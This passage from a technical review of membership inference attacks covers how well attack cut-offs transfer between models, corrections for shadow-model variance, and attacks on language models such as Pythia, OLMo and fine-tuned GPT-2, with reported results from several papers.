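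The ImageNet advantage has not appeared in every experiment. Zarifzadeh and colleagues ran the same attack on their own ImageNet models, and it identified 0.06% of members at an FPR of 0.01%. RMIA identified the same share with one reference model and 0.45% with four. Their target models were less accurate and their FPR was ten times lower, so these results do not directly contradict the earlier ones, but 27.7% looks like a favourable case.

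Preen and Smith point to a more basic weakness, which is that the second model can learn what is normal for a record only from similar records, and rare records have few. When Carlini and colleagues added unusual images, such as mislabelled photographs, to a CIFAR-10 training set, those images were the easiest members to detect. Quantile regression may therefore set its least reliable cut-offs for the people most at risk.

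### Neighbours instead of models

*Calibrating One-Round Membership Inference with Neighbors*, a November 2026 workshop paper by Francesco Rita, Jie Zhang and Florian Tramèr, does without extra models. It keeps the offline LiRA test, but the attacker gets the OUT scores by querying the target on many records similar to the one being tested, rather than querying many models on that one record. The attacker then fits the bell curve to those scores.

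The substitution assumes that the target treats similar records alike, so that its score on a close non-member approximates the score an OUT model would give the record itself. The neighbours must not be too close, because if the record was a member, training on it also made the target more confident about near-copies. Their scores raise the estimated OUT scores and make the record's membership harder to detect. In one example, lightly altered copies of a training image scored like a member, and more heavily altered copies came closer to the true non-member scores.

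Rita and colleagues got neighbours by taking the most similar images of the same class from a held-out test set, or by having the image generator Stable Diffusion produce variations of the record. An auditor who saved snapshots during training can also score the neighbours on an early snapshot, from before the model memorised individual images, but an outsider will rarely have one.

The experiments tested 500 images on 64 models for each setting. The table shows the share of members found at a false positive rate of 0.1%. RelaxLoss is a training method that limits the gap between members' and non-members' losses.

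| Target | One loss cut-off | Test-set neighbours | Generated neighbours | Generated, early snapshot | Offline LiRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 23.4% | 78.9% | 82.6% | 85.0% | 97.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.3% | 74.9% | 95.9% | 99.0% | 99.7% |
| CIFAR-10, RelaxLoss | 1.1% | 20.2% | 20.0% | 21.5% | 69.2% |
| CIFAR-10, differential privacy | 0.7% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 2.5% | 12.2% |

Rita and colleagues gave all 500 images wrong labels to make the models memorise them, so these rates are far above those in ordinary tests, where LiRA found 8.4% of CIFAR-10 members. The results are useful for comparing attacks in an audit that plants such images, but they do not estimate the risk to a typical record. On undefended CIFAR-10 models, neighbours recovered most of LiRA's advantage over a single cut-off. With either defence, LiRA found at least three times as many members. On CIFAR-100, the wrongly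 labelled images were so easy to detect that test-set neighbours did worse than no calibration.

Rita and colleagues also made two choices for the generated neighbours that require a list of members, which an outsider would lack. They tried several settings of the image generator and reported the best result, and they chose the early snapshot that revealed the most about membership. They found no way to tell in advance whether a set of neighbours is close enough to the record but not too close, because the right distance depends on how strongly the target memorised the record, which the attacker does not know.

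## Checking whether the threshold holds on another target model

An auditor can use a target-tuned cut-off, set on the target's own labelled records, as researchers usually do in published evaluations. An outsider has to set the cut-off on shadow models and apply it unchanged to the target, which is called threshold transfer. The outsider picks a nominal false positive rate (FPR), but the achieved FPR, the share of the target's non-members that the attack flags, may differ, and the outsider never sees it.

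To measure how often an outsider would be wrong, researchers have to set the threshold without the target's membership labels, then count the false positives.

### 256 models, each in turn the target

Jebreel and Sánchez checked whether the threshold holds on another target model for LiRA, which compares the target's score on a record with the scores of shadow models trained with and without it. For each dataset, they trained 256 models, each on a random half of the records, and attacked every model in turn with the other 255 as shadow models. On CIFAR-10, each target had about 25,000 member images and 25,000 non-members. They tried a threshold tuned on the target's own records, labelled as members or non-members, and the median of the thresholds that the other 255 models would have needed.

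They trained the targets in three ways. For the baseline, they copied the original LiRA experiments. For the anti-overfitting recipe, they distorted the training images more heavily, randomly switched off a tenth of the network during training (dropout) and penalised large parameters more strongly. For transfer learning, they kept these measures but started from a network trained on ImageNet and adapted it with five passes over CIFAR-10. The table shows the share of members found at an FPR of 0.1% with cut-offs tuned on the target.

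| CIFAR-10 target | Accuracy on unseen images | Online LiRA | Offline LiRA | One loss cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 93.6% | 10.3% | 3.3% | 0.10% |
| Anti-overfitting | 94.1% | 2.7% | 0.5% | 0.11% |
| Anti-overfitting and transfer learning | 97.0% | 0.5% | 0.1% | 0.11% |

Flagging 0.1% of all records at random would find 0.1% of members, so the single loss cut-off did no better than chance on any of the three kinds of target. LiRA lost most of its power, and the models' accuracy rose. LiRA with shared variances declined a little less steeply, finding 9.1%, 3.5% and 0.8% of members on the three. The transfer-learning models also had a different architecture, but a pretrained network with the same architecture as the baseline gave a similar result (0.8% for ordinary online LiRA).

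Online LiRA's TPR also fell on CIFAR-100, from 15.8% to 3.1% with anti-overfitting training and to 2.4% with transfer learning added. On the purchase records it fell from 4.5% to 0.8%. On the German traffic signs it was already 0.3% for the baseline, which barely overfit.

### What happened to the carried-over cut-off

On the baseline CIFAR-10 models, the shadow cut-off for a nominal FPR of 0.1% gave an average achieved FPR of 0.101%, with a standard deviation of 0.022 percentage points across the 256 targets. The attack found as many members as it did with a target-tuned cut-off. On the anti-overfitted models, the achieved FPR averaged 0.189%, with a standard deviation of 0.871 points.

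Jebreel and Sánchez focus on a nominal FPR of 0.001%, where an attacker's claims should be most reliable. With 25,000 non-members, that rate allows only 0.25 false positives, so a threshold tuned on the target has to be just above the highest-scoring non-member, and the attack flags no non-members. The PPV is then 100% whatever the share of members, but any attack that ranked even one member above every non-member would also have a PPV of 100%.

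The next table shows the CIFAR-10 results when the cut-off came from the shadow models instead. The ± values are standard deviations across targets, and the last two columns give the average PPV if 10% or 1% of the tested records are members.

| CIFAR-10 target and online attack | TPR | Achieved FPR | PPV, 10% members | PPV, 1% members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3.99% | 0.002% ± 0.003% | 99.5% | 94.7% |
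| Anti-overfitting | 0.22% | 0.033% ± 0.466% | 90.9% | 66.5% |
| Anti-overfitting, shared variances | 0.64% | 0.002% ± 0.003% | 96.7% | 80.1% |
| With transfer learning | 0.08% | 0.017% ± 0.045% | 70.8% | 49.1% |
| With transfer learning, shared variances | 0.08% | 0.002% ± 0.003% | 83.5% | 59.3% |

If the target model is heavily overfitted, an attacker can reuse a threshold chosen on another model and still make reliable membership claims. The scores of members and non-members are so far apart that a small error in the threshold hardly matters.

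In the second row, the standard deviation of the FPR is 14 times the average. An FPR cannot be negative, so a very few targets account for nearly all the false alarms. The figures would fit a single target with an achieved FPR of about 7% and 255 others close to the intended rate. For offline LiRA on the same models, the average FPR was 0.262% and the standard deviation 4.138 points, which would fit one target on which the attack flagged about two thirds of all non-members. The average PPV of 91% is therefore a poor guide to any particular target. Most targets had a lower FPR than the average, and an outsider who attacked the exceptional one would not know that its FPR was unusually high.

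Jebreel and Sánchez conclude that cut-offs transfer poorly once models generalise well. Their results support this for ordinary LiRA on CIFAR-10, but with shared variance the achieved FPRs are as steady as the baseline's. A likely cause of the poor transfer is ordinary LiRA's separate variance estimate for each record, which becomes unreliable when member and non-member scores nearly coincide. On anti-overfitted CIFAR-100 models, the cut-off transferred well even with separate variances (achieved FPR 0.002% ± 0.003%), yet the PPV was only 70% when 1% of records were members. The attack found just 0.3% of members there, so even a few false positives lowered the PPV substantially.

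Very low rates are also harder to target, because the cut-off depends on fewer records. On the anti-overfitted CIFAR-10 models, half of the cut-offs for a 0.001% rate differed from the median cut-off by more than 27%, compared with 7.5% for a 0.1% rate.

### Overconfidence and uncertainty

Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Impact of Uncertainty and Calibration on Likelihood-Ratio Membership Inference Attacks*, offer a theory of why LiRA gains so little advantage against some target models. They calculate upper limits on the attacker's advantage from three properties of the target.

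Three properties affect whether the threshold holds on another target model. The first is how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy. A model is calibrated if, for example, it is right on 80% of the records to which it gives 80% confidence. This is different from calibrating an attack to each record. An overconfident model gives its training records more confidence than its accuracy justifies, and the attacker exploits the excess. The second property is how unpredictable the labels are in themselves, and the third is how much the model has failed to learn because its training set was small.

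Models with the same calibration can therefore differ in how much they leak. If the labels are noisy or the training data scarce, an equally well calibrated model spreads its probability more evenly on both seen and unseen records. Scarce data also make it harder for the attacker to guess what the target learned, because models trained on different small samples differ more. But a small training set often makes a model overconfident too, which helps the attacker, so scarce data can help or hinder the attack overall.

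Zhu and colleagues report that their limits predicted the attacks' success well in simulations. But the theory assumes that the attacker has trained enough shadow models to know the member and non-member distributions exactly. It covers how much an attacker could learn with a perfect cut-off, not the errors from a cut-off that is wrong for the target.

### From error rates to one accusation

Even if the threshold transfers perfectly, the attack still has a problem when members are rare. Suppose an attacker tests 100,000 records against the anti-overfitted CIFAR-10 model, where the attack has a TPR of 2.7% and an FPR of 0.1%.

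| Share of members among the records | Members flagged | Non-members flagged | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,350 | 50 | 96% |
| 10% | 270 | 90 | 75% |
| 1% | 27 | 99 | 21% |

If the achieved FPR were 0.2% instead of 0.1%, the three PPVs would be 93%, 60% and 12%. The error in the cut-off barely changes the PPV in the balanced test, but nearly halves it when members are rare.

### Repeatable and correct are different things

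An attacker who trains a new set of shadow models may flag different people. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Membership Inference Attacks as Privacy Tools*. They kept one target model fixed and built each of seven attacks six times, using the same data but different random seeds. For each pair of versions, they divided the number of members that both caught by the number that at least one caught. Identical lists score 1, and two lists of 100 members with 57 in common score about 0.4.

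The loss-threshold attack scored 1 because it involves no randomness. The other six attacks, including LiRA, Attack R and Shokri and colleagues' attack, averaged less than 0.4. Jebreel and Sánchez cite this result as being for an FPR of 0.1%, but Wang and colleagues measured it at 10%.

Most of the disagreement came from how the attacker happened to shuffle and divide the data. Giving all the shadow models the same starting parameters changed the scores by no more than 0.05. Training more shadow models made the lists slightly more alike, but large differences remained.

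The loss-threshold attack repeats its false positives as consistently as its true positives, so its consistency is not a reason to trust it more. Two LiRA runs could produce different lists and both have almost no false positives, since each may have missed members that the other found. Low overlap between lists of true members means that a single run underestimates how many people are exposed. It is not by itself evidence that the people listed were wrongly identified as members.

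Agreement between runs can help remove false positives. When Wang and colleagues kept only the records that every version of an attack flagged, the FPR fell to nearly zero, and for LiRA, difficulty calibration and one other attack, more than 95% of the remaining records were members. Most of this gain came from the first six versions. However, with each version set to an FPR of 0.1%, most attacks consistently found fewer than 10 of 15,000 members. Shokri and colleagues' attack did not improve in the same way, so agreement is useful only if the attack is already good.

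Counting a record as a member if any version flags it catches many more members, about five times as many for some attacks at an FPR of 1%, but the false alarms also accumulate. Wang and colleagues set all their cut-offs using the true membership labels, so an outsider who combined runs would still have to find out the combination's FPR.

#### Does the same record stay at risk?

Jebreel and Sánchez tested whether LiRA flags the same images when the experiment is repeated, which matters to a developer who wants to protect the most exposed records. They ran the CIFAR-10 experiment 12 times, retraining all 256 models each time, and listed every image that LiRA detected in at least one of the 128 models trained on it. At a nominal FPR of 0.001%, two lists overlapped by about half. Of the 4,833 images that appeared on at least one list, 367 appeared on all 12. At 0.1%, 2,748 of 18,132 images appeared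 on all 12.

Because Jebreel and Sánchez retrained the targets too, some of the disagreement between lists reflects real differences between models. One model may expose an image that another does not, even if the developer trained both the same way. They therefore warn that unstable lists do not show that a particular deployed model is safe.

The images' rank order varied less between runs than the lists did. The researchers ranked all 50,000 images by the gap between their typical scores as members and as non-members. On average, 330 of the 500 highest-ranked images in one run were also in the top 500 in another, whereas two random selections of 500 would share about five. About 90% of the images that dropped out of the top 1% in some run were still in the top 6%. An auditor can therefore use LiRA to find a broad group of records at high risk, but one run is not enough to identify the few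 most exposed.

### When the shadow models do not match the target

Jebreel and Sánchez's attacker has shadow models with the same architecture, training procedure and data source as the target. They did not consider large differences in the data, so the false positive rates they achieved are those of an outsider who guessed nearly everything about the target correctly.

The original LiRA experiments tested what happens when the attacker guesses wrong about how the target model was trained, using 64 shadow models per attack. The attack worked best when the attacker guessed the architecture correctly, but shadow models with a similar architecture, such as a narrower version of the same design, worked almost as well. The optimiser, the rule for adjusting the parameters, barely mattered. The guess about how the developer altered the training images mattered most. The attacker uses that guess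 both to train the shadow models and to choose which altered copies of the record to submit.

The same experiments included publicly available CIFAR-10 models that other people had trained. Against a 34-layer network, LiRA found 5% of members at an FPR of 0.1% with shadow models of the same design, and 4% with 18-layer or 50-layer versions. The TPR at low FPRs fell more when the target had trained on CIFAR-10 and the shadow models on ImageNet pictures of the same ten kinds of object. The AUC rose considerably, however, and the experimenters could not explain why.

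*Is Difficulty Calibration All We Need?* tests its own attack, RAPID, in similar ways. RAPID trains a few reference models and one shadow model, then trains a small classifier to combine a record's plain score with its calibrated score. The attacker can also run the finished attack on the shadow model, whose members are known, and choose the cut-off that gives the desired FPR there. The paper notes that earlier attacks with reference models gave no guidance on choosing a cut-off for a low FPR.

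RAPID performed only slightly worse when the attacker's models had a different architecture from the target, except when one of the models was MobileNetV2, a compact design for phones. Training the attacker's models on ImageNet pictures also noticeably lowered the TPR at an FPR of 0.1%. The paper attributes this to different architectures and data producing different score distributions, so the classifier combines the two scores in a way that is wrong for the target.

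In these tests, as in those with LiRA, the researchers fixed the FPR at 0.1% and measured how many members the attack still found. The results show that mismatched shadow models make scores less informative, but not what FPR an outsider would get with a cut-off taken from those models. Jebreel and Sánchez cite these results as evidence that shadow cut-offs transfer poorly, which is a slightly different claim.

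The older shadow-model attacks provide some evidence on whether a threshold holds on another target model, because their thresholds were set using only the shadow models. Poorly matched shadow data doubled the FPR of one attack and nearly quadrupled that of another. These attacks had high error rates even when everything matched, but a threshold for a much lower FPR depends on far fewer records, so it is unlikely to hold up better under mismatch.

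### Shadow models that are too much alike

Shadow models can misrepresent the non-member distribution even if the attacker has the right training recipe and the right kind of data. Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) trace one such error to the common practice of drawing every training set from the same limited pool (*On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*).

Suppose that an auditor has 50,000 records and trains each shadow model on a random 25,000. Any two training sets have about half their records in common, so the models resemble each other more than models trained on entirely fresh data would. In the extreme case, where each model trains on the whole pool, all the training sets are identical. If N is the size of each training set and N₊ the size of the pool, then approximately

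variance among the shadow models = (1 − N/N₊) × variance with fresh training sets

When each training set contains half the pool, the variance is half what it should be, so the standard deviation is 71% of its correct value. Suppose a record's true scores average 2 as a non-member and 3 as a member, with a standard deviation of 1 both times. The AUC for that record is 0.76. Halving the variances raises the AUC to 0.84, so the record looks more exposed than it is.

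The narrow spread also makes the cut-off too low. Suppose an outsider uses offline LiRA with shadow models trained on halves of one pool, while the target's developer drew its training data afresh. For an FPR of 1%, the outsider sets the cut-off 2.33 estimated standard deviations above the non-member average, which is only 1.64 true standard deviations. About 5% of non-members would score above it. A nominal FPR of 0.1% would become about 1.4%. These figures assume that scores are normally distributed and that all the variation comes from the choice of training records, so they show how large the error can be rather than what to expect.

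An auditor may not notice the problem if the target was trained on data from the same pool as the shadow models, because its scores are then bunched together in the same way and the cut-off appears to hold. Jebreel and Sánchez trained each of their 256 models on half of a single data pool, so an outsider attacking an independently trained model would probably do worse than their achieved FPRs suggest.

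Jälkö and colleagues propose two corrections. The simple one divides each estimated variance by 1 − N/N₊. This costs nothing, but it goes too far if some of the variation comes from elsewhere, such as the random starting parameters, which a limited pool does not affect. The more careful correction separates the two sources:

observed variance = (1 − N/N₊) × variance from the choice of records + remaining variance

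To find both unknowns, the auditor trains shadow models with two different pool sizes. Suppose the observed variance is 1.1 when each model trains on a tenth of the pool and 0.7 when each trains on half. The factor in the formula falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and the variance falls by 0.4, so the choice of records contributes a variance of 1.0 and other sources contribute 0.2. The total is therefore 1.2, whereas applying the simple correction to the second set would give 1.4.

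Jälkö and colleagues tested the corrections on census records and on microscope images of lymph-node tissue. As each model's share of the pool grew, the uncorrected average AUC rose further above a reference value from models trained on a much larger population. Both corrections brought the average closer to the reference. On the census records, the simple correction overshot when the share was large, while the careful one stayed nearer the reference. They recommend always applying at least the simple correction.

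To plot TPR against FPR, the auditor must also spread out the target models' scores, separately for members and non-members. This requires knowing which records are members, so an outside attacker cannot make the same correction.

#### One cut-off, unequal error rates

LiRA calibrates the score to each record but usually compares all the likelihood ratios with one cut-off. Jälkö and colleagues show that the resulting false positive rate is an average over records whose own rates may be very different.

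Records A and B from the LiRA example illustrate this. Record A's scores average 2 when it is a non-member and 5 when it is a member. Record B's scores average 5 and 5.5, and every standard deviation is 1. Suppose the attacker flags a record if its likelihood ratio is above 10.

- Record A reaches a ratio of 10 at a score of 4.27. About 1.2% of models trained without A would score that high, and about 77% of models trained with it.
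- Record B reaches a ratio of 10 only at a score of 9.86. Fewer than one in a million models trained without B would score that high, and almost none trained with it.

The average FPR is about 0.6%, but a person with record A faces twice that chance of a false accusation, and a person with record B faces almost none.

To equalise the rates, Jälkö and colleagues standardise each score as offline LiRA does, subtracting the record's non-member mean and dividing by its non-member standard deviation. They reverse the sign for any record whose score is lower when it is a member. If the scores are normally distributed, all records then have the same non-member distribution, so one cut-off gives them all the same FPR. In the example, setting the FPR at 0.6% for both records lowers the average TPR from 38% to 35%.

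This drop follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, since a single cut-off on the likelihood ratio finds the most members for a given average FPR. An attacker who wants the longest accurate list of members should therefore keep the single cut-off. An auditor who wants to tell people what risk they face needs equal FPRs, and using the single cut-off will overstate the average risk at those rates.

In experiments at an FPR of 1%, the usual method gave higher TPRs than a reference calculation that used 4,096 shadow models to measure each record separately. The equalised method stayed close to the reference with 64 models. An accurate average can still hide the people most at risk. Jälkö and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which some records had a TPR of 99.9% at an FPR of 0.1%, while the average over all records was 4%.

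### Checks on a reported result

A reader can test most published claims about membership inference with a few questions and a little arithmetic.

- Who set the cut-off, and on which model? If a paper gives a TPR "at" some FPR without explaining where the cut-off came from, the researchers probably tuned it on the target. A claim about outsiders should give the achieved FPR, and its spread over many targets.
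- How many non-members did the researchers test? If they tested 25,000 and flagged none, the true FPR could still be as high as 0.012%, at the usual 95% confidence (three divided by the number tested). With 500 non-members, it could be 0.6%, so such a test cannot support a claim about an FPR of 0.1%.
- Is the TPR large enough compared with the FPR? The PPV of 95% that Jebreel and colleagues require when 10% of records are members needs a TPR 171 times the FPR. If 1% are members, it needs to be about 1,900 times. The worked case above manages 27 times.
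- Would anyone deploy the target? Jebreel and colleagues accept a model if its training accuracy is at most 10 percentage points above its accuracy on unseen data, and if its accuracy is within 5% of the best available. The baseline CIFAR-10 models pass the first test despite the large gap in their losses, so it is better to ask for the losses as well. Across 41 kinds of model, Jebreel and Sánchez found that LiRA generally did better the higher the ratio of the loss on unseen records to the loss on training records. A ratio near 1 is reassuring only if the model is accurate, since one of their models reached 1.00 by learning almost nothing.
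- Did the target and the shadow models share a pool of data? If so, find out what fraction of it each model trained on, and whether the researchers corrected the variances.
- What did the attacker guess wrong? A test with matching architecture, training and data gives the best case for an outsider. If the researchers did try a mismatch, check whether they measured the achieved FPR or only the TPR at a fixed rate.
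- If the result is an accusation about one person, did it recur with new shadow models, and what is the FPR for that person's record? A low average FPR does not answer the second question.

An outsider can also run a check on the actual target. Records created after the developer trained the model cannot be members, so the share of them that the attack flags estimates the achieved FPR. About 3,000 such records with no false alarms would support a claim that the FPR is at most 0.1%. The new records must be about as hard to predict as the ones under suspicion, or the estimate will be off.

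## When the target is a large language model

A large language model predicts text one piece at a time, and its developer may train it on trillions of words, mostly from the web. An outsider attacking a commercial chatbot lacks the data, training procedure and computing power to imitate it. An auditor inside the company may have the data and the procedure, but can rarely afford even one extra training run.

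Loss-threshold attacks remain possible because they only require querying the model, but the attacker still needs known non-members to set the threshold. When a developer keeps its training sources secret, outsiders often cannot tell which texts are non-members, or whether those texts resemble the training data.

### Loss on a passage of text

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position gives a probability to every token that could come next. The token that actually comes next acts as the true label. The attacker therefore needs only the text and the model's token probabilities, which open models and some paid services reveal. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks on LLMs are Rushing Nowhere*, define the loss on a passage of n tokens as the average over those tokens:

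loss = −(1/n) · Σ log(probability of token k, given the tokens before it)

If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 50%, 10% and 90%, their losses are 0.69, 2.30 and 0.11, and the loss on the passage is the average, 1.03. Meeus and colleagues warn that models are rarely trained on a short passage by itself. An attacker who tests an excerpt without the preceding text may miss part of what the model learned.

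According to *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026), most attacks on language models score a text by its token probabilities. Plain loss has the same weakness here as with classifiers, because some texts are easy for any model to predict. Attackers who cannot train reference models have tried corrections that take less computation.

- Subtract the loss of another public model on the same text.
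- Divide the loss by the size of the text after compression with zlib, a standard program that shrinks repetitive text more.
- Subtract the average loss on slightly altered copies of the text (the neighbourhood attack).
- Average only over the least likely tokens (Min-K%).

*JUMP* (2026), a paper on models that fill in masked tokens, corrects for difficulty using only the target model. It adds the entropy of the model's prediction at a position to the log-probability of the token there. The sum compares the token's log-probability with its expected value under that prediction.

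### Near-chance results in 2024

*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri et al., 2024) tests the plain loss and the four corrections on Pythia, a family of open models with up to 12 billion parameters. Pythia's developers trained it on the Pile, a public text collection. The paper takes members from the Pile's training part and non-members from its test part, and cuts each text to at most 200 words. The table shows the AUCs for the 12-billion-parameter model, where an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

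| Attack | Wikipedia | GitHub code | Whole Pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.516 | 0.678 | 0.513 |
| Loss minus another model's loss | 0.579 | 0.559 | 0.558 |
| Min-K% | 0.517 | 0.683 | 0.521 |
| Loss divided by zlib size | 0.524 | 0.690 | 0.515 |
| Neighbourhood | 0.520 | 0.660 | 0.511 |

GitHub was the only data source that gave an AUC above 0.6 for any attack or model size. Duan and colleagues suggest that these models memorised little because they were trained on so much data and on each text so few times. Pretraining, the first stage of training on general text, usually makes about one pass (epoch) over the data, whereas earlier successful attacks targeted models trained for ten or more. In a separate set of models, the attacks improved steadily with more passes.

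Members and non-members also share text. On average, 32.5% of the seven-word sequences in the Wikipedia non-members and 76.9% of those in the GitHub non-members appeared in the training data. The distinction is also fragile when a member is slightly altered. When Duan and colleagues replaced a single random token in a member, the loss attack never flagged the altered text, even at a cut-off that flagged 10% of ordinary non-members.

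The reference attack did best overall, but only with a well-chosen reference model. Most of the public models Duan and colleagues tried as references worked poorly, and they picked the best one by experiment, which an outsider who doesn't know any training members cannot do. Good reference models are also hard to find, because they need similar but mostly separate training data and developers tend to collect everything they can from the same web.

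### Four thousand reference models

These results could mean that the attacks were weak or that pretraining leaves little to detect. In *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tried to determine which. They trained more than 4,000 models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on C4, a public collection of web pages. The largest models trained on 50 million texts from a pool of 100 million. The researchers ran LiRA, which compares the target model's loss on a text with the losses of other models, some trained on that text and some not.

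This attacker knew the architecture, the training procedure and the data source exactly, but LiRA's AUC stayed below 0.7 on models trained in the usual way, with one pass over the data and 20 tokens per parameter. The AUC was 0.699 for the 85-million-parameter model, 0.547 for the 489-million one and 0.553 for the largest, so it showed no steady trend with model size. Doubling the number of reference models from 128 to 256 raised the AUC by only 0.2%, so more computing would hardly have helped.

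The attack worked better when the model had trained on each text more times. Against a 44-million-parameter model, its AUC was 0.620 after one pass over the full dataset and 0.744 after two passes over half of it, although the total number of tokens was the same. Against a 140-million-parameter model, the AUC rose from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the tenth.

LiRA could provide little support for an accusation, even for the texts it scored highest. Of the top 1,000, 713 were members and 287 were not, which is a PPV of 71%. Half of the pool were members. If only 1% had been, the same error rates would have given a PPV of about 2%.

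LiRA's predictions for individual texts were also unstable. For many members, its chance of labeling them correctly was close to 50% and shifted with the order of the training data. Longer texts and texts used late in training were easier to identify.

### Detecting the date instead of membership

Hayes and colleagues knew which examples were non-members because they chose the training data. Researchers attacking someone else's model often picked non-members by date. The WikiMIA benchmark, for example, takes Wikipedia pages about events from before 2017 as members and pages from after the start of 2023 as non-members. Training data collected between those dates should include only the older pages. Researchers who tested attacks this way reported AUCs of around 0.8.

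Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, showed that an attack can do well on such tests without access to the target model. One of their "blind" attacks finds the dates mentioned in a text and calls it a member if none is later than a chosen year. Another, a bag-of-words classifier, learns which words are more common in members. On WikiMIA at an FPR of 5%, the date attack identified 52.3% of members and the word classifier 94.7%, compared with 43.2% for the best published attack with access to a model. Blind attacks also beat the best published result on each of the seven other benchmarks they examined.

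A shorter gap between the dates of members and non-members leaves smaller clues to membership. One benchmark uses scientific papers posted in February 2023 as members and papers posted in March as non-members. The March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4", which OpenAI released that month, or a label from a conference with a March deadline. Searching for words more typical of February found 2.7% of members at an FPR of 1%, slightly more than the best published attack.

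Non-members from the wrong dates also give an attacker the wrong cut-off. When Duan and colleagues replaced their Wikipedia non-members with articles written from August 2023 onwards, the reference attack's AUC on the largest model rose from 0.579 to 0.796. The newer articles shared fewer phrases with the training data, so they were harder for the model to predict. An attacker who sets the cut-off on such articles will flag many older articles that the model never trained on. The same problem weakens any check that counts how many newly created records the attack flags.

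Meeus and colleagues found that bag-of-words classifiers could also tell members from non-members on six date-split and similar datasets, often better than the attacks did. They recommend instead using the random training and test split of an open model, inserting random unique sequences into the training data, fine-tuning a model on a random part of a dataset, or correcting statistically for differences between the two groups. Even a random split can produce groups that differ if researchers remove duplicates from the test part by comparing it with the training part, since this changes only the test part. Word classifiers have reached AUCs of up to 0.86 on some splits of Duan and colleagues' benchmark.

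### Tests with fair non-members

*CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by using checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Developers shuffle the training data before they start, and some publish the shuffled order along with the checkpoints. The texts that a model has processed by a given checkpoint are members, and those it has not yet processed are non-members. Because the order is random, the two groups differ only by chance.

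The test used Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters at training step 97,000, when they had almost finished their first pass through the training data. Blind classifiers, which do not use the target model, had AUCs between 0.490 and 0.505, so the member and non-member groups were alike. Six published attacks that train no reference models, including the plain loss and Min-K%, had AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513, and none was significantly better than chance at any model size. An attacker needs only the target to run most of these attacks, but testing them this way requires the full training data, its order and a checkpoint, which most developers do not release.

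In an October 2026 experiment, reported in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues measured what a reference model adds. They repeated the last 50 billion tokens of the main training of OLMo 2 1B, an open one-billion-parameter model from the Allen Institute for AI. They used the same data in the same order, except that they replaced 0.135% of the tokens with their own documents. These came from 7,814 pairs matched by source, length and difficulty. A coin flip decided which document in each pair the model trained on, which made the other a fair non-member for comparison.

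The institute's original model was a nearly ideal reference because it had trained on the same data without the inserted documents. Banaei and colleagues compared it with references that an outsider could more plausibly get. The table covers 4,832 pairs whose documents were new to the model and appeared in its training data at most once. Its last column gives the number of matched pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting that the model trained on the collection, at a 5% false alarm rate.

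| Reference model | AUC for one document | Pairs needed for a collection |
|---|---|---|
| None, plain loss | 0.519 | – |
| None, best score | 0.566 | – |
| Public checkpoint from before the final stage | 0.603 | 87 |
| Same training with the data in another order | 0.745 | 14 |
| Original model without the documents | 0.767 | 13 |

The best score that doesn't use a reference model corrects each token for the target model's own uncertainty, using the same formula as *JUMP*. An outsider who repeated the training with the data in a different order would get most of the benefit of the ideal reference model. That requires the full training recipe and the exact data mixture, which are available for an open model such as OLMo but not for a commercial one.

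Even with the ideal reference, the attack identified only 3.8% of members at an FPR of 1%. At those rates, 17% of flagged documents are members if one document in 20 is a member, and fewer than 1% are if one in 500 is. Repetition made detection much easier. For scientific papers that the model was trained on once, twice, four times and eight times, the attack identified 6%, 14%, 41% and 79% of members. These rates are rough because, with about 100 pairs at each level, the cut-off depended on only one or two papers.

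Much of the difficulty comes from the non-members. Most of the inserted text came from scientific papers, and the model got better at predicting all such papers, including those it never trained on. This general improvement was nearly twice as large as the extra improvement from training on a particular paper (0.0421 against 0.0232 per token). If one cut-off is used for every kind of text, the non-member papers determine how strict it has to be.

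When Banaei and colleagues set a separate cut-off for each kind of text, the attack found 52% of the members among posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, but still only 5.5% among full scientific papers. To set these cut-offs, the attacker must know non-members of each kind.

Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) argued in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that attacks on language models work, but only if the attacker tests many documents together. The finding that 13 pairs are enough supports this claim, provided that the comparison documents match the tested ones. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 papers that the model had never seen with StackExchange non-members, the test wrongly classified the papers as members more than 99.9% of the time. Testing more documents does not remove this kind of error, because it affects all of them.

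### Fine-tuned models and their public base

Many developers fine-tune a public model, which means continuing its training on a smaller, specialised dataset, such as a company's emails. An attacker can download the public model and use it as a reference without training anything. The equivalent reference was weak in Banaei and colleagues' experiment, because each document was a tiny part of 50 billion tokens and the model was trained on it once. Fine-tuning often uses a few thousand texts several times each.

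EZ-MIA, the attack in *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026), uses only the tokens that the fine-tuned model fails to predict as its first choice. Training raises the probability of missed tokens more than that of tokens the model already predicts well, which have little room to improve.

1. For each missed token, subtract the base model's log-probability from the fine-tuned model's.
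2. Add up the increases, add up the sizes of the decreases, and divide the first sum by the second.

If the log-probabilities of three missed tokens change by +0.5, +0.3 and −0.2, the score is 0.8/0.2, or 4. A high score suggests membership. The attack queries each model once per text.

EZ-MIA was tested on models fine-tuned on 10,000 texts, with 10,000 non-members drawn from the same dataset. On GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, fine-tuned on encyclopedia text, it found 66.3% of members at a false positive rate of 1%. The previous best attack, which fine-tunes its own reference model on text generated by the target, found 17.5%. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, EZ-MIA found 14.0% and the previous best attack found 1.8%.

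How the developer fine-tunes the model matters more than the model's size. Full fine-tuning adjusts every parameter, while LoRA keeps the base model fixed and trains a small set of added parameters. The table shows the share of members found at an FPR of 1% on a set of news articles.

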